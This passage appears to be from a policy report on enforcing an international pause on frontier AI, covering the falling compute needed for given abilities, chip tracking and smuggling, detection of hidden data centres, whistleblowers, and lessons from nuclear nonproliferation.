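This estimate covers only pre-training, and it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill disputes this assumption and argues that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than estimated.

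Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 tests of 179 models into a single scale of ability. They also needed to know how much ability extra compute buys when methods stay the same. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation contains several sizes that Meta trained in the same way. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. The best models were gaining another 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. The extra compute needed to produce the same gain would be:

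e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

The central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, but the range runs from 1 (no fall) to 50. Estimates from the three Llama generations were 5, 4 and 20 times a year, each based on only four models.

### The case for 60 times a year

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the simple method. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures their ability with an index that averages ten tests. At each level of the index, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average weighted towards the levels with more data. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

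Two models from Alibaba make the high figures more believable. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on the tests. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall about 40-fold a year.

But the estimated rate varied enormously between levels. At one level the requirement fell twofold each year, and at another it fell 30,000-fold. The line for the 30,000-fold estimate began with Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, though nobody's methods had improved that much in a week.

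Readers of the analysis raised several objections. Developers may tune newer models to do well on tests, and test questions may leak into the training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are uncertain, which matters a lot because an estimate that is too low can make a model appear to have set a new record for low training compute.

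The author accepted that tuning and leaks were important limitations. He thought reasoning should count as progress, as the transformer did, and that inference is usually too cheap to matter to a criminal or a state. He had corrected several errors in the compute figures, some of which had pushed early versions of the result to 200-fold. One critic claimed that Grok 3 and a large Llama model accounted for most of the result, but withdrew the claim when removing them lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16.

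In the end, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. He or she predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year on the same index, but expected the index to exaggerate the true rate. Recent catch-up progress has probably been well above threefold, though no particular figure is very reliable. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### Better data and copied abilities

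A tenfold fall each year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from data. Developers once trained on largely unsorted web pages, but now they filter the text, pay specialist companies for new material and use existing models to generate more.

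A small model can also learn from a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an ability, but only once some model already has it. This matters for a halt because the compute requirement for dangerous AI might fall fairly slowly until somebody builds the first one, and then very quickly for everyone who can learn from it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) has some evidence of a gap between these two rates. Over the period it covers, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient, whereas the compute needed for some modest abilities fell by a factor of as much as 8,000.

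### From 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose training an AI with a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP today. The table shows how long it would take for that requirement to fall to 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in the MIRI draft, and how long until sixteen H100s could do the training in 100 days.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until sixteen H100s can do it in 100 days |
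|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 times | MIRI, forecast | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | MIRI, highest estimate | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The faster the compute requirement falls, the less the starting point matters. If the ability really takes 10^28 FLOP, governments gain about two years at the slowest rate, but only nine months if the requirement falls 20-fold a year. The fastest rates are for matching abilities that AI already has, so they may be too high for an ability that no AI has reached.

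Chips are also getting cheaper, which reduces the cost of each FLOP but not the number needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth rate of about 1.3-fold a year for the computing power a dollar buys. Renting chips for a 10^27 FLOP run costs about a billion dollars. After three years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, the same ability would cost $37 million, or $17 million if chips also got cheaper at that rate. Under a treaty that tracked new chips and restricted research into better ones, a secret project would gain less from cheaper chips, because those it had already hidden would not get any faster.

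### Who benefits first

Greater efficiency lets small developers catch up, but the largest developers still tend to reach new abilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that the largest developers have also been increasing their spending faster than others, which widens their advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

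But a growing lead doesn't make the followers safe. If a certain level of AI ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, a small developer that reaches that level is dangerous even if the leader is far ahead by then.

The leaders can also remove the delay themselves by publishing their models' weights. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The developers of these open models are mostly large companies, so the gap doesn't show that a small group could train one that soon, but a small group may not need to if it can download one. If the first dangerous model were closed and the gap stayed the same, governments would have about four months before people could download something similar.

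The number of very large models is also growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models that had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, including two trained with more than 10^26. They then projected how much compute developers would have and how they would divide it between large and small models. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, the threshold in California law (90% intervals). Their data leaves out many less prominent models, so the true numbers could be higher.

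A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models, many of them far behind the leaders. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that better algorithms could let developers improve their models without ever crossing it. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. In their median forecast, this would capture 14 to 16 new models every year. A moving threshold suits regulators who want to watch the leaders, but it would not work for a halt, because it rises as the leaders advance.

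### Would fewer chips mean fewer ideas?

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on chips might slow the fall in the compute that dangerous AI needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting researchers either to eight H100s or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

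But the experiments were getting bigger. Excluding those that needed hardly any compute, the amount they used was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and a strict limit might have more effect. Barnett's count also gives a small adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and it leaves out failed experiments and closed companies' unpublished work.

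The most important advances may depend more on compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates methods that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. On a small version of GPT-2, Josephson and his colleagues found that three methods that help models of any size reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of 3.5. He credits the transformer, which helps large models most, with a factor of 10 to 50. He concludes that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

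Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach a similar view by experiment. They trained small transformers and small models of the older type they replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. They estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times as efficient, but that it made runs of 10^22 FLOP more than 3,000 times as efficient. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

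This is less encouraging for supporters of a treaty than it looks. The experiments were tiny, so the figure for large runs is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. Even if that figure is right, the MIRI draft would permit runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, far larger than the ones on which those methods already cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,000. A limit at that level would still have allowed nearly all of that gain.

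An advance that helps only large models may also take little compute to discover. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4×10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about 42 minutes. In a related objection to Josephson's argument, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The MIRI draft would require such experiments to take place in monitored facilities, so it would at least restrict that kind of research.

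Researchers would also adapt to scarce compute. Barnett expects them to turn to methods that take less compute to develop and suit smaller models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead to algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. Such algorithms would be the greatest threat to a treaty.

Chip limits would therefore probably slow the fall in the compute requirement somewhat, but not enough by themselves. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that continued algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse. MIRI guesses that stopping the top 500 researchers would cut progress to a third of its present rate. If the present rate is 20-fold a year, the fall from 10^27 to 10^24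 FLOP would then take 6.9 years instead of 2.3. If the present rate is threefold a year, the same fall would take almost as long, about 6.3 years, without any research ban.

### When AI does the research

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all of it. A company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and their discoveries would make the automated researchers better. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests this would happen, and that AI could become dramatically more capable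 within months, even without more chips.

They discuss two obstacles. Automated researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and training each new model could take months. They answer that better algorithms make experiments and training runs faster too. This answer is weaker if the best algorithms show their advantage only in ever larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

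Epoch AI finds that the newer evidence has mixed implications for runaway acceleration. Calculations like Eth and Davidson's used a low estimate of past progress, and a higher one makes such acceleration more likely. But they also ignored how much of that progress came from larger training runs, and accounting for this makes it less likely. The review's author leans against a runaway acceleration but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. That would reduce a requirement of 10^27 FLOP to 10^22. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in a week, and the MIRI draft requires no permission for it.

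A treaty might not stop the compute requirement from falling if it came too late. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, and a model able to do research on its own could look for better algorithms without a large training run. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people used models for as well as what they trained.

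## Whether hidden chips and projects can be found

A treaty can still work if the compute requirement falls, as long as dangerous AI takes more chips than anyone could gather in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory tried to estimate how many chips someone could gather in secret in *How to Catch a GPU*. They start from the principle that inspectors must control any group of chips large enough to break an agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: watching the chips that owners have declared, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding undeclared ones.

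For each enforcement task, Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the point at which enforcement would fail as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. They expect that inspectors could watch declared chips and track new ones even if dangerous AI needed far fewer chips than it does now. They expect an agreement to fail first at finding undeclared chips, which gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the eight published plans they compared deal mostly with chips that inspectors already know about.

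### Watching declared chips

Inspectors know where a declared chip is, but they have to find out what it is doing. They could work on site, use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. Because they would check each chip individually, the checks would be no less reliable if dangerous AI needed less compute, but inspectors would have to watch more sites, which would cost more.

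Some of these tools are still experimental. MIRI's summary of its researchers' 2026 workshop papers describes software that distinguishes training from other work by a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. Another of the papers shows that an inspector can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware, which makes it harder for an owner to pass one computation off as another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes installing special verification hardware in data centres. It also proposes that rival states set up a data centre that both have verified, where they could check each other's records without seeing the secrets in them.

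In March 2026 MIRI warned that existing chips might not be secure enough for inspectors to test a declared model reliably if a well-resourced state tried to mislead them. Switching the chips off avoids this problem, but only if the state lets inspectors do it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen if one caught the other cheating.

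### Tracking new chips

New AI chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make their parts. ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's processor plants are the best-known bottlenecks, but memory and packaging are just as important. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory at scale, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor.

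Figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) suggest that inspectors could best count AI chips by tracking advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers produce both almost entirely for AI, so inspectors would have few other customers to rule out. The four leading American designers of AI chips took 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging by late 2025, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers need those wafers too.

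If governments could no longer track chips, they could stop production by closing a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If weaker chips became good enough, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be larger than the data centres that inspectors had failed to find.

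Successful tracking would also make the search for undeclared chips easier. Hidden sites could get no new chips, so inspectors would only have to find those made before tracking began. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If this continued, each nine months of delay would roughly double the stock that inspectors had to search for. MIRI's Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips before they have agreed on anything else.

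### Smuggling and Chinese production

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have still reached the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

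Epoch AI combined two estimates, one of about 530,000 H100-equivalents based on chips missing from legitimate sales, and one of about 700,000 based on reports from dealers inside China. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000, though many of these are allegations that no court has yet tested. The rest is an estimate of undetected chips. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the missing chips, which is the main reason the interval is so wide. Customs records also conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

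These figures suggest that a treaty could miss more chips than its designers expect. MIRI's author guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its agreement, and the central estimate of smuggling into China alone is above that range. But the American controls are much harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because one government is trying to enforce them against buyers in another country, where selling the chips is legal. Under a treaty, China would have promised to register the chips, and its police could search for them. Hidden chips would be harder to find if the Chinese government itself wanted to keep some back, because American inspectors would have no reliable sales records to check its declaration against.

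China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions about Huawei's output that it considers very aggressive.

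Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and if it had to rely on Chinese suppliers, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China is also unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. But half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are probably inference chips that use a slower kind of memory, so inspectors who counted only high-bandwidth memory would miss them.

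Even a small share of world production can be a lot of chips. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 23 sites with 10,000 each. Foreign suppliers could slow Chinese production by refusing to sell parts, but not stop it. Tracking all new chips would require inspectors to have access to the Chinese factories, so China would have to take part in the agreement.

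### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten begin the search with ownership records. They cite Epoch AI's finding that the world had 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million belonged to companies it could name. The count appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch AI assigns to China as a whole and 3.36 million with other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

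Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales and then divides them among large customers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Nobody has traced the 15.7 million chips individually to their buyers. Small mistakes in this method can change the results a great deal. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" category, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing altogether. Governments could get much better figures by requiring manufacturers to disclose their records.

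Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the world's chips, partly because it includes only large facilities. Some chips are not yet in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, which would mean that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and another four million had been sold but were not yet in use. An agreement would have to account for those four million through sales and delivery records.

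Inspectors can also look for the buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 needs cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software looked for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

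Electricity records also expose large data centres more easily than small ones. Researchers have estimated that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt, the power that 100 H100s need, and in the United States alone millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. Inspectors also need the electricity company's help to see these records, whereas a satellite can photograph a site without anyone's permission.

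Outsiders can learn quite a lot about a very large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and supplies its equipment with 170 megawatts. The estimate draws on satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment. But Huawei has not hidden the site, and Epoch AI also used the company's disclosures.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government tried to hide a site, even one with 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They have little evidence about this and treat it as very uncertain.

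They also warn that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research, the satellite test. The test shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may have better methods and can combine images with intercepted messages and informants. Scher and colleagues also count on mandatory reporting, sales records and inspections at short notice, and they expect clusters to become quite hard to find only below about 100 chips. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

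### What an undetected site could train

At 50% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^19 FLOP per second. It could pass the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and California's threshold of 10^26 in about four months. The table compares sites of different sizes.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it | Training possible in 100 days |
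|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High | 9×10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high | 9×10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much lower | 9×10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 9×10^23 FLOP |

On this evidence, governments could probably enforce Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP against a project that was not well hidden. They could not fully enforce the MIRI draft's limit, which a site with about 120 chips could break within 100 days, or the 10^25 FLOP limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list for the "Compute Pause Button" plan, which a site with about 1,200 chips could break in the same time.

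Even so, governments need not choose the highest limit. A legal limit mainly restricts declared chips, which inspectors can watch at sites of any size. Raising the limit would not make a hidden site with 1,000 chips easier to find. A low limit at least forces anyone who wants a larger training run to do it in secret, with whatever chips they can hide.

Whether that is enough depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. A site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, and somebody might well discover the project in that time. But if the requirement fell tenfold each year, a project that started a year from now could train an equally capable model on the same chips in four months. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the project would have to wait about two years before it could train the model that quickly.

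More efficient chips also make detection harder, because cooling equipment and electricity records reveal how much power a site uses, not how much computing it does. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips perform 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation. With chips five times as efficient as the H100, a 10-megawatt site could perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. A Chinese project that relied on Huawei's chips would need a more conspicuous site, because they use more power for the same amount of computing. At Horinger, they use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as an H100 does. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, so inspectors would need to find smaller facilities.

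### People who could reveal a project

A secret project also needs people, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check that nobody is doing banned AI research. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to uncover secret projects. Governments could start protecting whistleblowers immediately, whereas many of the technical checks still need years of development.

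A global agreement could also include rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reported a secret government project would risk much more than a job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The size of a project matters here too. Suppose each member of staff has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others:

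500 people: 1 − 0.99^500 = 99%

20 people: 1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

The real chance that staff expose a hidden project could be far lower in a state that selects loyal staff and punishes the relatives of those who talk. Staff also influence one another, so their decisions about whether to talk are not independent. A project small enough to avoid detection by satellite would also tend to have fewer people who might expose it.

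Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, so inspectors could also interview those a secret project would be most likely to recruit. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets members request an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening people.

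Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people expect the law to be enforced. The researchers who continued might be the most determined ones, or those whose government had asked them to.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and one such cluster is enough to develop about half of recent innovations. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its methods on more chips. These tests would reveal the team to inspectors if it used a registered data centre, but not if it had a large enough site of its own.

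Companies that used to build frontier models would be easier to supervise, because inspectors know where they are. Auditors could work inside them, much as the American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI could also screen their code and show inspectors only the suspicious parts, which would protect trade secrets. If a company's models kept improving faster than its permitted work could explain, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

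These human sources become less useful if AI can do the research, because a secret project would then need hardly any experts. Inspectors could check whether AI models running on registered chips are doing banned research. But running a model takes so few chips that inspectors could be confident only if they were watching nearly every cluster in the world. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, especially if AI becomes good at research before governments reach an agreement.

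He suggests preventing developers from building such models, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. A low score would not be conclusive, because nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability that the tests failed to bring out.

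## What nuclear nonproliferation achieved and why

The effort to control nuclear weapons is the longest test of whether governments can stop a dangerous technology from spreading. In 1946 the great powers failed to agree on international control of the bomb. In 1968 they settled for a treaty under which five states could keep their nuclear weapons and all other members agreed not to acquire them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most experts once expected. Whether this is encouraging for an AI agreement depends on why so many countries did not build them.

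### The failed plan of 1946

Some officials saw the danger of an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In a September 1944 memo, two senior American science officials warned that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. They assumed that inspections alone would not stop a state from cheating, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would gain an advantage if the system broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

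Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He opened by offering the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The Soviet Union would first have to let outsiders survey its resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn halfway through without giving up much.

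Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

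Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. The two governments had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, as Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts in the magazine Asterisk. The argument about the veto probably mattered less than it seemed to, since the only real sanction against a great power was war. The order of the steps mattered more, because whichever side moved first would have been exposed if the other had then stopped.

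The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had predicted months earlier that this would most likely happen by mid-1953. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

A halt to AI development would avoid part of this problem. Neither the United States nor China has an ASI to give up, and both could stop their largest training runs on the same day. They would still have to agree on which country reveals its chips first, and the leader would sacrifice more.

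### The bargain of 1968

Most forecasters of the 1950s and early 1960s thought the bomb would spread to any country able to build it. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with that ability had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s.

The prospect worried the Soviet Union too, and the two superpowers began serious negotiations in 1965. Under the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. All other members promised not to acquire the weapons and to accept safeguards inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology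 and get help with it.

The treaty was weak at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out for decades, as did several other states with weapons programmes. Governments began to strengthen the treaty after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries drew up a list of equipment they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Membership of the treaty rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975, and has since reached 191.

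Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists today's nuclear-armed states as Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the weapons since India's test, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up in exchange for economic and security assistance.

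The treaty did much less to restrain the states that already had weapons. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 between them. The world total had fallen to 12,241 by January 2025, but most of the reduction came from decisions in Washington and Moscow rather than from the promise they made in the 1968 treaty.

### Material that inspectors can weigh

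The plutonium and highly enriched uranium in nuclear bombs come from specialised plants. Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that routine inspections can detect even the tiniest traces of these materials.

IAEA inspectors use a threshold called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The inspectors try to plan checks that would detect a missing significant quantity before a state could turn it into a weapon.

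*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how the checks work. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the plants with their declared designs and watch them with cameras. They depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, to find undeclared plants.

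The cameras matter because no measurement is exact. Suppose inspectors can measure the plutonium passing through a plant to within 1%. If the plant handles 800 kilograms a year, 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, could go missing without showing up in the measurements. AI chips are easier to count than powders and liquids, but there are millions of them. A 1% error in the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty secret sites with 10,000 each.

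A significant quantity serves the same purpose as a compute threshold, but physics limits how far it can fall. Kennedy's warning was based on a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given him a month earlier. According to that study, many more countries would probably acquire nuclear weapons if the cost of the weapons fell by a factor of two to five. By comparison, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three every year on the slowest of the main estimates.

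### Why most states held back

Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons suggests that the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium saved the world. Robichaud gives more credit to politics. He argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons because the great majority weighed the pros and cons and decided against them. About two dozen other countries keep some ability to build a bomb in case they change their minds.

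McNamara's study allows a small test of these explanations. It named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973.

| State | What happened | American promise of protection |
|---|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 | No |
| Israel | Secretly built a bomb in 1967 | No formal promise |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 | No |
| South Africa | Built six warheads, dismantled in 1989 | No |
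| Sweden | Considered the bomb but never built one | No |
| Australia | Considered the bomb but never built one | Yes |
| Japan | Never built one | Yes |
| West Germany | Never built one | Yes |

All three states under American protection went without nuclear weapons, while four of the other five built them. This fits the view that security guarantees kept states from building nuclear weapons, but the sample is very small and there are exceptions outside it. Britain and France tested bombs as members of NATO, and Sweden, which had no formal ally, gave up the idea of building one. The guarantees were also partly threats, since an ally that built a bomb risked losing its protection. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies with little need for promises.

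Cooperation between the superpowers clearly helped, and it was remarkable in the middle of the Cold War. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, show that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. But the two rivals gave up little under the NPT, because they were agreeing to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. SALT limited their own weapons, and ControlAI concedes that it did not fully succeed in reducing their arsenals.

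Many countries also had little use for the bomb. It was expensive, it might provoke their neighbours, and it earned no money. Robichaud thinks a global norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more than guarantees, export controls or the threat of sanctions. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty that made their region free of nuclear weapons, which reassured each country that its neighbours were not building any. The effect of the norm is hard to separate from that of low demand, since a state with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by renouncing it. The norm also did not stop members of the NPT such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea from starting secret programmes.

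Because fissile material is hard to make, nuclear weapons projects were slow and expensive, which gave other governments time to notice and react. Determined governments could still succeed, as North Korea and Pakistan did, although neither was rich. The same difficulty has kept everyone except states from building a nuclear weapon, including terrorist groups, companies and private individuals.

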